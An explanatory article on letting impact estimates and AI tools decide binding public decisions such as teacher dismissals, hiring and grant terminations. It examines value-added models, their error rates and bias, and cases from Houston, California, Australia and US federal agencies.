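# Letting AI impact estimates decide who holds a public post, and other binding official decisions

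## What does it mean to let an impact estimate decide?

Governments make binding decisions that change someone's legal position, such as appointing or dismissing staff, awarding or ending grants, and granting benefits or claiming them back. For some of these decisions, officials now rely on a calculated estimate of how much difference a person or project makes. Between 2011 and 2015, the Houston school district in Texas scored many of its teachers on their effect on pupils' test results and proposed dismissing some of them for low scores. A private company, SAS, calculated the scores with secret software, so neither the teachers nor the district could recalculate them, according to the *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas.

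The Houston score is an impact estimate, which is a calculated figure or grade for how much a person, an act or a project changes an outcome compared with what would have happened otherwise. Statisticians call what would have happened otherwise the counterfactual, and nobody observes it. A class has one maths teacher in a given year, and nobody can run the year again with a different one. In the usual notation, Y(1) is the outcome with the teacher, course or grant in question, and Y(0) is the outcome without it. The impact is the difference, Y(1) − Y(0), but only one of the two outcomes happens to any given person.

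An impact estimate therefore has to use other people's results to work out what would have happened otherwise. Houston's model compared the growth in test scores of a teacher's pupils with the statewide average for the same grade or course. Such a comparison is only as good as its assumptions. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) sets out several, including that, among people who look alike in the records, who got which treatment was effectively random. A head teacher breaks that assumption by giving the most troubled children to the colleague who handles them best, for reasons that aren't in any database. The children's troubles may then lower that teacher's estimate.

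### Forecasts, labels and fixed rules

Most figures that public bodies calculate about people are forecasts, not impact estimates. Liu and colleagues find that the common practice is to predict an outcome from past data without explicitly accounting for how any decision affected it. *Prediction Policy Problems*, by Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, explains the difference with two people who both care about rain. One faces a drought and is deciding whether to pay for a rain dance, so she needs to know whether dancing causes rain. The other sees clouds on the way to work and is deciding whether to take an umbrella. He needs to know only the chance of rain, because the umbrella won't change it.

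Some public decisions mainly require a forecast, like the decision to carry an umbrella. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of hip and knee replacements for elderly Americans. Doctors already understand what the operation does for a patient, and mainly lack a forecast of whether the patient will live long enough to benefit. In other decisions, a forecast and an impact estimate pick different people. Suppose a job centre has one training place. Anna has a 20 per cent chance of finding work without the course and 25 per cent with it; for Ben the figures are 50 and 75. An official who goes by need gives the place to Anna, because her chance without it is lower. An official who goes by impact gives it to Ben, because the course raises his chance more. The first official sorts people by E[Y(0) | X], the expected outcome without help given everything on record about the person (X). The second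 sorts them by E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X], the expected difference that help would make. Neither rule is correct in general. Liu and colleagues accept that serving the neediest first may fit ordinary ideas of fairness, and ask only that agencies make the choice openly.

A predicted outcome can also differ from a person's impact when the decision is about a job. Pupils from comfortable homes may do well under nearly any teacher, so a forecast of high marks for the class can be correct even though the teacher has almost no impact.

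In December 2020 Services Australia, the agency that runs the country's welfare payments, advertised a large batch of mid-level posts and drew about 18,000 applications. It sorted them through online tests, questionnaires and self-recorded video answers, some of them scored with AI assistance, according to the Merit Protection Commissioner's *Annual Report 2021–22* (2022). Such tests are meant to forecast who would do the job well, but nobody calculated how much better the agency would run with one candidate than with the next.

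The distinction between forecasting and estimating impact is less clear for someone who has never held the post. Kleinberg and colleagues, for example, include predicting which teacher will add most to pupils' results among their forecasting problems. At the hiring stage, an impact estimate can only be a forecast of impact, so it can be wrong both as a forecast and as an estimate of impact at the same time.

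Labeling a thing means deciding whether it belongs to a category, which is different from estimating its impact. In March 2025 Justin Fox, a staff member of the Department of Government Efficiency (a unit of the US president's office), was looking for grants to cut at the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal funding agency. He gave ChatGPT short grant descriptions and asked of each: "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Fox never defined the term for the chatbot, according to *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026), in which a federal judge held the mass termination of more than 1,400 grants unlawful. ChatGPT answered "yes" for a history of how the plastics industry got cities to rewrite their building codes. A reader can normally check a label against the category's definition, but here there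 was none. Even with a definition, a "yes" would not have shown what the project would achieve.

With a fixed rule, such as "the post goes to whoever has the most points", officials add up points or check conditions, and the result decides the case. Polish job centres used such a rule on unemployed people from 2014 to 2019. According to GISWatch, a series of reports on digital rights, each entry in a jobseeker's file earned between 0 and 8 points, and the sum determined the person's profile and therefore the kinds of help they could apply for. Fixed rules are old, and agencies tend to fall back on them when they have no predictive model. Liu and colleagues cite research which found that the priority categories for American housing vouchers mixed local ties, health needs and traditional notions of the deserving poor. People can object that a clerk added up wrongly or that the rule is unfair,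 but not that an estimate of their impact is wrong, because the rule doesn't estimate impact.

Each kind of figure needs a different check. An employer can compare a forecast with how the person later performs, at least for the people it hires. An impact estimate can't be checked this way, because it depends on what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can observe.

### Degrees of delegation

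Software has no legal power to appoint or dismiss anyone. An estimate "decides" when an official with the power to make a decision, or the institution behind that official, delegates it by letting a system's output settle it. *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* (2024) treats automation as a spectrum, and it helps to distinguish five positions on that spectrum for binding decisions about people. Several examples below involve forecasts or point scores rather than impact estimates, because agencies can delegate decisions to any kind of figure.

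1. Officials read the estimate along with other evidence and may give it no weight. Liu and colleagues describe a large pilot in which caseworkers received a suggestion of the best employment programme for each jobseeker, based on the programme's estimated effect.
2. Officials use the figure to rank people. This sounds mild, but where places are scarce the order settles most of the outcome. Many American cities have ranked homeless people for housing support with a questionnaire called the VI-SPDAT, which measures vulnerability.
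3. The figure sets a default, and an official who wants a different result has to justify it or work for it. Polish clerks could refuse the profile that the computer produced, but the rules made it difficult to change a person's category, according to HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research.
4. A consequence follows at a cut-off. In Houston the school board counted a teacher as ineffective at an index of about −2, and it tracked how many such teachers left. An expert witness for the teachers pointed out that −2.01 and −1.99 do not differ in any meaningful way, yet they fell into different categories.
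5. The output is the decision. Services Australia's applicants had to pass a benchmark at each step to reach the next, and the process needed no selection panel to sift or interview them. For an applicant who fell short, the test result was the rejection.

A decision's place on this scale can differ between the regulations and everyday practice. Poland's labour ministry meant the profile as advice and left the final say to staff. Yet AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports early statistics suggesting that clerks overrode the computer in just under 1 in 100 cases. AlgorithmWatch explains that clerks mostly lacked the time to consider cases in detail and feared repercussions from their supervisors, though very good profiles could in principle also lead to a rate that low.

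Neither reason is unique to Poland. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) quotes earlier research by Wagner and colleagues on people who "rubber stamp" a prepared decision because they lack the time, context or skills to make their own. It adds that officials may follow the computer to reduce their own responsibility, and that people tend to believe computers, which is called automation bias.

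Houston's school district shows how an institution can make an advisory score binding in practice without a written rule. The district told the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas that the score was only "one factor", which an officer hearing a teacher's case might or might not consider. But the district had set a goal of keeping no more than 15 per cent of its ineffective teachers, had defined "ineffective" by the score, and had judged its principals on whether the district met the goal. The court wrote that, given these policies, "it beggars belief" that a hearing officer would freely disregard the score.

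In the employment pilot, by contrast, caseworkers largely ignored the suggestions, even though these were based on estimated effects, which are arguably the more relevant thing to know about a training course. How sophisticated a figure is seems to have little to do with how much it influences decisions. Targets, workloads and what happens to the person who disagrees probably matter more.

The reach of many laws, however, depends on the human's formal role. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveys laws that restrict only decisions made "solely" by automated means, of which the European Union's data protection regulation is the best known. Read literally, such a law might not cover decisions that a clerk signs off, even if the clerk approves 99 results out of 100.

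### Public posts and what the state owes their holders

A public post is a job in the service of the state, and the law usually limits both how the state may fill it and how the state may end it. The state must commonly fill posts on merit. The Australian Public Service, for instance, must promote the candidate best suited to the duties. The limits on ending a job depend on its terms. Some Houston teachers had continuing contracts, which had no end date and which the district could terminate only for good cause. American courts treat a job on those terms as a kind of property, and the Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids a state to take property without due process of law. A job, benefit or right that the law guards in this way is called a protected interest. Teachers on probationary or fixed-term contracts also had a protected interest in their jobs, but only until the term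 ended.

This protection does not cover many things that matter to employees. The Houston opinion cites a 2016 ruling in Tennessee that teachers had no protected interest in performance bonuses, so those who missed a bonus because of a low score had a much weaker claim.

Applicants usually have less protection than holders because the state is not taking away anything they already have. In the Australian recruitment round, Services Australia promoted 747 existing public servants. Other permanent staff at lower grades who had wanted the same roles could ask the Merit Protection Commissioner for an independent review. Review committees examined 115 of the promotions and overturned 11, or nearly one in ten. The rate across the whole service was below one in a hundred the year before, and the Australian Public Service Commission's *Merit in the APS* gives about 3 per cent for 2024–25. The committees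 examined only promotions for which someone had requested a review, so these results do not give an error rate for all 747. Applicants from outside the public service, who may have failed the same tests, had no right to this review.

Due process is the notice, reasons and fair chance to answer that the state owes a person before it takes away a protected interest. The Houston opinion brings together its two purposes in American case law. Due process lets people feel that the government has treated them fairly, and it catches mistakes before someone loses a job. The duty to give reasons serves both purposes because it lets an employee facing dismissal contest the facts and requires the official to have a reason to write down.

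A Texas school district that dismisses a teacher must give reasons detailed enough for the teacher to show any error in them. An impact estimate makes that difficult. If the district tells a teacher that her index is −2.3, she knows what counted against her, but she cannot tell whether someone typed in a wrong test score or the software contains a fault. Because of this problem, the court refused the district's request to throw out the teachers' due process claim. It treated the problem as separate from the question of whether even a correctly calculated score measures good teaching.

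### Why the closest evidence is old

The best-documented cases of public employees losing their jobs over an impact estimate involved value-added models, which are statistical models that estimate a teacher's effect on pupils' test scores. These were not AI in the present sense. Houston adopted its model about a decade before ChatGPT existed and had stopped using it by 2016. Of the newer systems described above, ChatGPT labeled grants and the Australian tests forecast how applicants would perform, which are different tasks from estimating someone's effect.

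Value-added models are still the closest thing to a test of the idea because they combine features that the newer cases have only in part. They estimated impact, a consequence followed from the estimate, and the people affected held legally protected posts. Those people could therefore sue, and their lawsuits revealed internal targets and admissions that agencies seldom publish. The central difficulty, that nobody can observe the effect being estimated, is also the same whatever software is used. Liu and colleagues say their framework applies to generative AI as much as to older statistical methods.

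The newer tools are worse than Houston's index in one respect. The index made some allowance for luck by dividing a teacher's raw score by its standard error, a measure of how far an estimate is likely to be from the true value by chance. A language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, will readily grade a person's impact if an official asks, but the grade has no standard error unless someone estimates one separately.

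## Why would a government want this?

Supporters of delegation usually start with the failings of the current system. They say that managers rate nearly everyone as good, politicians find jobs for their friends, and long service protects staff whatever they achieve. They add that an agency with 18,000 applications, like Services Australia, can't read each one carefully. There is evidence for most of these complaints, but it is mainly about the weaknesses of human judgement and much less about the accuracy of the AI estimates that would replace it.

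### Appraisals that barely tell staff apart

The best-known evidence comes from American schools. *The Widget Effect* (Weisberg, Sexton and colleagues, 2009), a report for the nonprofit The New Teacher Project, studied 12 school districts in four states. In districts that rated teachers only "satisfactory" or "unsatisfactory", more than 99 per cent were rated satisfactory. In districts with more grades, 94 per cent received one of the top two. Yet 81 per cent of the administrators surveyed said that their school had a tenured teacher (one with a permanent, protected post) who performed poorly. At least half of the districts had not dismissed any tenured teacher for poor performance in five years.

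A review published by NEPC, an education policy centre at the University of Colorado, objected that the report left out its sampling strategy and survey response rates, but the main finding has held up. Kraft and Gilmour, in *Revisiting The Widget Effect*, collected ratings from 24 states that had since overhauled their evaluation systems. In the vast majority of them, fewer than 1 per cent of teachers were rated unsatisfactory. The reforms did have some effect in places, since the share rated below "proficient" ranged from 0.7 per cent in one state to 28.7 per cent in another. Still, if managers keep giving high ratings after a reform meant to stop them, taking the job of rating away from them starts to look reasonable.

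It is less clear how many weak teachers the ratings hide. An administrator who knows of only one can answer yes to the survey question. If 4 in every 100 tenured teachers performed poorly and were spread randomly across schools, about 80 per cent of schools with 40 tenured teachers would have at least one. The survey is therefore compatible with appraisals that rate about 96 in 100 teachers correctly.

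The US federal government currently has the same complaint. In September 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets personnel rules for federal agencies, capped the share of employees who can receive high ratings at 40 per cent (Federal News Network, *OPM sets 40% cap on high performance ratings for federal employees*, 2026). OPM expects the smaller group of highly rated employees to receive bigger bonuses. It has also made it easier for agencies to give top performers $25,000 bonuses (Newhouse, *$25,000 bonuses for top-performing feds*, 2026).

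A cap forces managers to spread their staff across grades, but it doesn't tell them who belongs in which grade. A calculated score would also spread employees out, but so would a lottery, so the spread doesn't show that the score is accurate. Anyone who wants to replace appraisals with an estimate has to show that it identifies weak performers more accurately, and near-identical ratings from managers are no evidence of that. Weisberg and colleagues wanted administrators to keep rating staff, with districts training them and holding them accountable for their ratings. For dismissals, they wanted a one-day hearing where an arbitrator would check whether the district had followed its process and judged in good faith.

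### What replacing the weakest staff might gain

In *The Economic Value of Higher Teacher Quality* (2011), the Stanford economist Eric Hanushek estimated that replacing the bottom 5 to 8 per cent of teachers with average ones could move the United States near the top of international rankings in maths and science. He valued the resulting economic growth at about $100 trillion in present value, meaning future gains converted into today's money.

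Such large totals come from adding up small yearly gains. Suppose teachers' effects follow a bell curve, and a teacher one standard deviation (a common measure of spread) above average raises pupils' scores by 0.2 standard deviations a year. The weakest 5 per cent of teachers are, on average, about 2.06 standard deviations below the mean. Replacing them with average teachers would raise the average pupil's score by 0.05 × 2.06 × 0.2, or about 0.02 standard deviations a year. Over 13 years of school, the gain would be about 0.27 standard deviations, which is a lot for a whole country.

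The argument depends on several assumptions. Districts have to know who the weakest teachers are, and average replacements have to be willing to take the jobs. Higher pupil scores have to cause economic growth, not just accompany it. The gains also have to last. If half of what pupils had gained faded each year, the total in this example would level off at about 0.04 instead of reaching 0.27. Even if the other assumptions hold, a district with imperfect teacher scores would gain less than Hanushek's figure, which assumes perfect selection.

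The size of the reduction depends on how well anyone can pick people. *Productivity and Selection of Human Capital with Machine Learning* (Chalfin, Danieli and colleagues, 2016) compared employers' existing judgements with predictions made by machine learning, which finds patterns in past data.

The first test used records of 1,949 officers whom the Philadelphia police hired between 1991 and 1998. The researchers gave the software information the department had at the time of hiring, such as past dismissals, arrests and lie-detector results, but not race. They trained it on part of the data to predict which officers would later be involved in a shooting or face complaints of abuse, and checked its predictions on the rest. They then simulated replacing the tenth of officers ranked riskiest with officers from the middle of the ranking. Shootings would have fallen by 4.8 per cent, with a margin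 of error from 0.2 to 8.8 per cent. The same exercise with the department's own ranking of recruits produced no clear change.

This is about as direct a comparison with human judgement as there is in the literature, and the human ranking did badly. But the gain was small. About 5 per cent of the officers had been involved in a shooting, so in a group of this size the department would have had to replace about 195 people to have roughly five fewer officers with a shooting on their record. In an appendix, Chalfin and colleagues acknowledge that neither ranking predicted misconduct well, and that many of their records were unconfirmed allegations.

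The second test came closer to an impact estimate than the police test did, because it forecast teachers' value-added scores rather than misconduct. Chalfin and colleagues used two years of test results, classroom observations and surveys for 664 maths teachers and 707 English teachers to predict each teacher's score in the third year. Replacing the predicted bottom tenth with average teachers raised maths scores by 0.0167 standard deviations across all pupils, and English scores by 0.0111. For pupils whose own teacher changed, the gain was ten times as large. On the assumptions used above for Hanushek's argument, identifying the weakest tenth perfectly would have raised maths scores by about 0.035, so the software captured perhaps half of the possible gain.

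Principals' ratings of the same teachers did better than *The Widget Effect* might suggest. The software's advantage over those ratings was 0.0072 in maths and 0.0057 in English. By subtraction, a district that acted on its principals' ratings would have got about half the gain without any software. Principals seem to know a fair amount about who teaches well, even if they don't put it in official appraisals. The software's advantage over a conventional value-added model was smaller still, and not statistically significant once that model also used two years of earlier test scores.

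All these gains come from simulations. No police force or school district hired or dismissed anyone because of the predictions, so the results can't show how staff would behave once they knew they could lose their job because of a score. Chalfin and colleagues point out that they had data only on recruits whom the police had accepted, so they could not say whether any of the rejected applicants would have done better. They also note that they had no measure of crime prevention, and an officer may face few complaints because they rarely stop anybody. For teachers, they assumed that finding enough average replacements would require a 6 per cent pay rise. Even after including that cost, they calculated that using the software might be two or three times as cost-effective as cutting class sizes by a third. There is separate evidence from districts that did dismiss teachers for low scores.

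### Results against seniority

Many public employers decide who stays by length of service. Critics say that the public pays for results, and that a school should not lose a gifted young teacher to keep a poor one with longer service. In California, they took this argument to court and used estimates of teachers' impact as evidence.

Nine pupils sued California over its job protections for teachers in *Vergara v. State of California*, which the state's Court of Appeal decided in 2016. Under the laws they challenged, districts had to decide on tenure by March of a teacher's second year. To dismiss a tenured teacher for poor performance, a district had to give written notice, allow 90 days for improvement and, if the teacher contested the charges, win before a panel of one judge and two teachers. Districts also had to lay off the newest teachers first, with narrow exceptions. The pupils argued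 that these laws kept "grossly ineffective" teachers in classrooms and so denied some children equal protection.

Raj Chetty, an economist then at Harvard, testified for the pupils. Using value-added models, he estimated that pupils taught for one year by a teacher in the bottom 5 per cent would together earn $1.4 million less over their lifetimes than a class with an average teacher. He also found that, of the teachers laid off in Los Angeles, about 48 per cent were better than the district's average and about 5 per cent were in its top 5 per cent. If the district had chosen teachers at random, those figures would be expected to be 50 and 5 per cent. Hanushek also testified in the case, as he records in *Vergara v. California, 2014*.

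Other witnesses said districts rarely dismissed teachers. Dismissal cases took between one and ten years and cost between $50,000 and $450,000. Of about 277,000 teachers in the state, roughly two a year lost their jobs for poor performance through the full formal process.

The trial judge struck down all the challenged laws in 2014. He took his estimate that 1 to 3 per cent of teachers were grossly ineffective from David Berliner, an expert for the defence. Berliner had called value-added models "notoriously unreliable", but under cross-examination he agreed that four years of data should be enough to identify very bad teachers.

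The defence had good arguments for seniority. Jesse Rothstein, an economist at Berkeley, testified that job security helps districts attract teachers, and that seniority costs little to administer and doesn't depend on dubious evaluations. Susan Moore Johnson of Harvard had studied four districts elsewhere that were free to lay off teachers by performance but still used seniority, because ranking people by effectiveness was difficult and contentious.

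Los Angeles also removed far more teachers under the existing laws, and became stricter about tenure, without needing impact estimates to decide any case. The number of teachers who were dismissed or resigned to avoid dismissal rose from 16 in 2005–06 to 212 in 2012–13, partly because the district began to open a case whenever a teacher received two poor evaluations. When it started to require a proper review before granting tenure, the share of teachers who got it fell from nearly all to half.

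Random error in the value-added scores can also distort Chetty's layoff figures. If the scores had been pure noise, any layoff rule would have produced about 50 and 5 per cent. His findings on later earnings suggest that they were not, but random error would still make seniority look less related to good teaching than it is.

In 2016 the California Court of Appeal reversed the judgment, for reasons that had little to do with statistics. The court held that children who happened to get a bad teacher were not a group that equal protection law could recognise, because all they had in common was the harm. Poor and minority children were such a group, but administrators, not the laws, decided which schools the weak teachers worked in. The judges accepted that the laws might keep more ineffective teachers in post than another system would, but held that it was not their job to decide whether the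 laws were a good idea. The state's Supreme Court declined to take the case.

So the pupils lost, though no court ruled that the estimates were wrong. But their evidence described thousands of teachers as a group. A district that lays off teachers by score has to be right about each one, which is much harder.

### Favouritism

A minister can give a post to a party loyalist, and a manager can use an appraisal to settle a grudge. Software can apply the same weights to every file and leave out details that invite prejudice. The OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence* describes an interview robot, developed by the Swedish municipality of Upplands-Bro with a private company, that assesses first-round candidates without data on their age, sex, clothing or looks.

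Software that learns from past decisions may copy the prejudice in them. Cowgill argues in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* that it need not copy all of it, because human selectors are inconsistent as well as biased and occasionally let through someone they would normally reject. If those people do well, the software can learn from their results that the usual rejections were mistakes. Employers whose selectors are both inconsistent and biased therefore have the most to gain. Cowgill expects algorithms to reduce bias, but to eliminate it only under extreme conditions. The experiment that tested the idea involved software engineers at a large company, so its results may not apply to political patronage.

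Software that marks consistently can still be partial, because somebody chooses what it rewards. OPM used to ask applicants for federal jobs to write about their favourite executive order, a type of presidential directive. After a court order, it replaced the question with one less about politics and more about following instructions (Wagner, 2026, *Following court order, OPM replaces “favorite EO” question for jobseekers*). Software could have marked the original essays with perfect consistency and still have put every applicant through a political test.

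Governments don't always want less discretion. For 45 years American agencies have used a list of 12 criteria, the Douglas factors, to set and justify punishments for misconduct. In July 2026 officials who wanted to scrap the list called it too restrictive and "mechanistic", according to *Trump wants to scrap a key framework for federal employee discipline* (Wagner, 2026). A government with this view may not want an AI score that overrules its managers, though it might welcome one that supports a decision it already wants to make.

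### Volume, cost and speed

Official plans for AI in personnel work tend to have more modest aims than the arguments above. The OECD finds that governments have mostly tried to make existing processes faster and more accurate. Ten agencies in Singapore use software to screen applications, while a chatbot sets and scores a written test. Britain's tax authority, HMRC, asks applicants for some junior roles to record answers to six questions, which software scores. France's strategy aims at higher productivity and support for complex decisions, as well as risk mapping and internal audits. *OPM Urges Federal Agencies to Advance AI Use in Hiring* (Edwards, 2026) reports that an OPM memo of August 2026 urged US agencies to use more AI in hiring to improve efficiency and quality.

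This argument is strongest when it compares software with what an overloaded agency would really do. An agency with 18,000 applicants would probably skim the forms in a hurry or set a crude requirement that removes most people at once, rather than convene a thoughtful panel for each applicant. Slow hiring also leaves posts empty in the meantime.

Faster sifting of candidates can still lead to worse appointments, and few agencies would notice. The OECD reports that there is little rigorous evidence that these systems work, and that governments have little to compare them with because they seldom measured how good their earlier appointments were. As a result, neither agencies nor their critics can show whether the software or the old panels chose better people.

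A government that wants faster decisions also has more reason to use forecasts and automated tests than impact estimates, which have to wait for records of what people achieved in the job. The OECD found few concrete cases of governments using AI to make predictions about their workforce, and it reports that most public administrations lack good data on their staff, the demands of particular jobs and individual performance. Schools are an exception, because they test their pupils every year and can link the results to a teacher. That is probably a large part of why the idea has mainly been tested on teachers.

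## How is a person's impact calculated, and how often is the result wrong?

A value-added model predicts what each pupil would score with an average teacher, then compares the prediction with the pupil's actual score. The teacher's estimated impact is the average gap across their pupils, adjusted for luck. The estimate can be wrong because one class is a small sample, or because the class differed from others in ways nobody recorded. Statisticians can calculate how much error to expect from small samples, but they still disagree about how much comes from unrecorded differences.

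### From pupils' scores to a teacher's estimate

Raj Chetty, who testified for the pupils in the California case, built one of the best-known models with two colleagues. Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2013), in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers I*, treat each pupil's test score as a sum of four parts:

A* = βX + μ + θ + ε

- A* is the pupil's score in the end-of-year test, measured in standard deviations from the average for the grade.
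- X is what the school district knows about the pupil. Earlier test scores matter most, but the model also uses such things as age, absences and the make-up of the class.
- β is the set of weights that turns this information into a predicted score, βX.
- μ is the teacher's impact, which is zero for an average teacher.
- θ is anything else that affected the whole class that year, like a dog barking outside on the day of the test.
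- ε is anything that affected only this pupil, like a bad night's sleep.

The district's records contain only A* and X, so the model has to separate the teacher's impact from chance events such as a barking dog or a bad night's sleep. It first estimates the weights from past data. Chetty and colleagues do this by comparing pupils who had the same teacher. Otherwise, if good teachers tended to get pupils with high earlier scores, the weight on those scores might include some of the teachers' impact.

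The model then subtracts each pupil's predicted score from the actual one. If it predicts 0.30 for a girl who did well last year and she gets 0.10, her gap is −0.20. Ā is the average gap across the teacher's pupils. Suppose it is also −0.20, so the class did somewhat worse than expected on average.

It would be rash to treat −0.20 as the teacher's impact, because a class of 25 can easily do badly by chance. The model therefore pulls the figure towards zero, the value for an average teacher, and pulls harder when it has less data. In the simplest case, where a teacher's real impact stays the same from year to year, the formula is:

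μ̂ = Ā × V(μ) / [V(μ) + (V(θ) + V(ε)/n) / T]

μ̂ is the final estimate of the teacher's impact, n is the number of pupils in each class, and T is the number of years of data, with one class a year. V is variance, a measure of how spread out values are: V(μ) across teachers, V(θ) across classes and V(ε) across pupils. The fraction that multiplies Ā is called the reliability. It would be 1 if luck played no part, and it gets closer to 0 as luck accounts for more of the differences between classes.

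Chetty and colleagues put the reliability of one year's results at 0.43 for elementary school maths, which shrinks the teacher's −0.20 to about −0.09. If her pupils fell short by the same average amount over three years, the formula would give a reliability of about 0.69 and an estimate of −0.14. The estimate shrinks less because three years of equally poor results are less likely to be due to luck than one.

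More years of data help less than the formula implies, because teachers change. Chetty and colleagues found that a class's results had a reliability of 0.43 for predicting the teacher's performance one year later, but only 0.25 after seven years. A district that waits for more data reduces the effect of luck, but judges people partly on how they used to teach.

The last step is to calculate a standard error. For the average gap Ā, before any shrinking, it is the square root of (V(θ) + V(ε)/n) / T. A bigger class (larger n) reduces only V(ε)/n, the part due to individual pupils, because a disturbance such as a barking dog affects the whole class, whatever its size. More years of data (larger T) reduce both parts, and three years cut the standard error to about 58 per cent of its one-year size.

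### Houston's index

Houston's estimates came from SAS's secret software, so outsiders can't say exactly how SAS handled each of these steps. But according to the opinion of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas, SAS divided each teacher's estimate by its standard error and called the result the Teacher Gain Index. Teachers with an index of 2 or more were rated "well above", those from 1 up to 2 "above", those from −1 up to 1 "no detectable difference", those from −2 up to −1 "below", and those under −2 "well below".

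A teacher with an estimate of −2.0 points and a standard error of 1.3 has an index of −2.0 / 1.3 = −1.54, which is "below". If she had the same estimate from three years of data, the standard error would be about 0.75 and the index −2.67, which is "well below". Her estimated impact is the same in both cases, but she is placed in a worse category in the second because the district has more evidence.

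Dividing the estimate by its standard error makes sense if the index is meant to show how sure the district can be that a teacher is below average, but it is a poor way to compare teachers. A second teacher with an estimate of −1.6 and a standard error of 0.75 has an index of −2.13 and is rated "well below". A third with an estimate of −2.4 and a standard error of 1.3 has an index of −1.85 and is rated only "below". The district's best guess is that the third teacher has the worse effect, but only the second counts as ineffective. New teachers have fewer years of data, so the index would tend to keep them in the middle categories, while experienced teachers would be more likely to land in the highest and lowest ones.

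### How often luck produces a bad score

As an illustration, if errors follow a bell curve, the standard error is right and the model has no other faults, then 2.3 per cent of exactly average teachers will fall below −2 in any given year. Over three years with independent errors, about 6.7 per cent will do so at least once, so a district that acted on any single bad year would flag about one average teacher in 15.

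A 2.3 per cent error rate can wrongly flag many people, because it applies to everyone who is average. Suppose that a district has 10,000 teachers. Of these, 500 have a true impact exactly two standard errors below average, and the other 9,500 are exactly average. By chance, half of the weak teachers score below the cut-off, so the district flags 250 of them and misses the other 250. It also flags about 2.3 per cent of the average teachers, which is 216 people. Of the 466 teachers flagged, 46 per cent are average.

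The result depends heavily on how common weak teachers are. The judge in the California trial used an estimate that 1 to 3 per cent of teachers were grossly ineffective. If 1 per cent of the 10,000 teachers were two standard errors below average and the rest were average, the district would flag about 50 weak teachers and 225 average ones, so more than four in five of those flagged would be average teachers flagged by chance.

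Real teachers vary along a range rather than coming in two types, and this affects how bad the errors are. Suppose that true impacts follow a bell curve and that one year's results have the reliability of 0.43 that Chetty and colleagues found. About 6.6 per cent of all teachers would then score below −2. Only about 5 per cent of those teachers would be average or better, rather than 46 per cent. A list of these teachers is probably good enough for deciding whom to offer coaching, but if it were used to dismiss the weakest tenth of teachers, about half of the people on it would not belong to that tenth.

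The best-known official estimate of these errors is less favourable. In *Error Rates for Measuring Teacher and School Performance Using Value-Added Models*, a report for the US Department of Education, Schochet and Chiang (2010) derived formulas and ran simulations to estimate error rates for systems that compare upper elementary teachers with their district's average. With one year of data, such a system would wrongly single out an average teacher about 35 per cent of the time, and would miss a teacher who really did differ from the average about as often. With three years of data, both rates fell to about 25 per cent. The two rates were lower, at 10 and 20 per cent, when errors were counted across all teachers whom a system could misclassify. Ratings of whole schools had less error than ratings of individual teachers.

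The gap between 35 per cent and 2.3 per cent comes mostly from the different cut-offs. If errors follow a bell curve, equal error rates of 35 per cent imply that the cut-off was only about 0.4 standard errors below average and the weak teachers only about 0.8. A cut-off of −2 would rarely flag an average teacher, but it would miss roughly 89 per cent of those weak teachers with one year of data and 74 per cent with three. Moving the cut-off reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so a district needs more data to reduce both.

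### The dispute over bias

The errors described so far come from luck and even out over time, but errors from bias persist. If a teacher's pupils are difficult every year in ways the records don't show, her estimate will stay too low, and more data will only shrink its standard error. An index like Houston's, which divides the estimate by its standard error, would make her situation worse.

The Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank, describes an early study that ran a value-added model backwards and found that it could predict pupils' fourth-grade scores quite well from who taught them in fifth grade. A teacher can't affect what a child learned the year before, so the model must have been picking up something other than teaching, such as the way schools sort pupils into classes.

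Chetty and colleagues tried to measure how much this distorts the estimates. They used records from a large city, later identified as New York, covering about 2.5 million children and 18 million test scores from 1989 to 2009, and linked most of the children to their parents' tax records. Ideally, they would have assigned pupils to teachers at random. With random assignment and unbiased estimates, if one teacher's estimate is one unit higher than another's, her pupils should score one unit higher on average. If her pupils score only λ units higher, the estimates have a "forecast bias" of 1 − λ. With a λ of 0.9, for example, a tenth of the predicted difference between teachers does not appear.

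The researchers could not randomly assign pupils to teachers in 20 years of New York school data, so they tested for bias in two other ways. The first used tax records, which included information missing from the model, such as family income and whether the parents owned their home. If schools had inflated some teachers' estimates by giving them richer children, the tax data should have shown it. The bias from this was at most 0.3 per cent. Richer children did get slightly better teachers, but the connection disappeared once the model accounted for the previous year's test scores.

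Tax records don't show everything about students, such as which ones are disruptive, so the other substitute relied on teachers changing schools. Suppose that a fourth-grade teacher with a very high estimate leaves. If the estimates are right, the next year's fourth-graders at that school should score lower than the previous year's by a predictable amount, because their teachers are weaker on average. Across many such arrivals and departures, scores changed almost exactly as predicted. The forecast bias was 2.6 per cent, with an upper limit of 9.1 per cent, and the researchers could not distinguish it from zero. Adjusting for students' earlier test scores removed most of the bias, which was more than 40 per cent in a model that left those scores out.

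In *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers* (2017), Jesse Rothstein, the Berkeley economist who had testified for the other side in California, repeated the analysis with data from North Carolina and got nearly the same results when he used the same method. He then checked whether the arrival of a better teacher coincided with higher pupil scores from the year before the pupils met that teacher. If staff changes are as good as random, it should not. But for each unit of improvement in the teachers' estimates, the new pupils' earlier scores were 0.144 units higher. Schools that gained better teachers seemed to be gaining better-prepared pupils at the same time, which would make the estimates look more accurate than they are.

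When Rothstein adjusted for this, λ fell to about 0.89. The original study had also left out classes whose teachers had no estimate from other years, and when he included those, λ fell to about 0.85. He therefore put the forecast bias at around 15 per cent.

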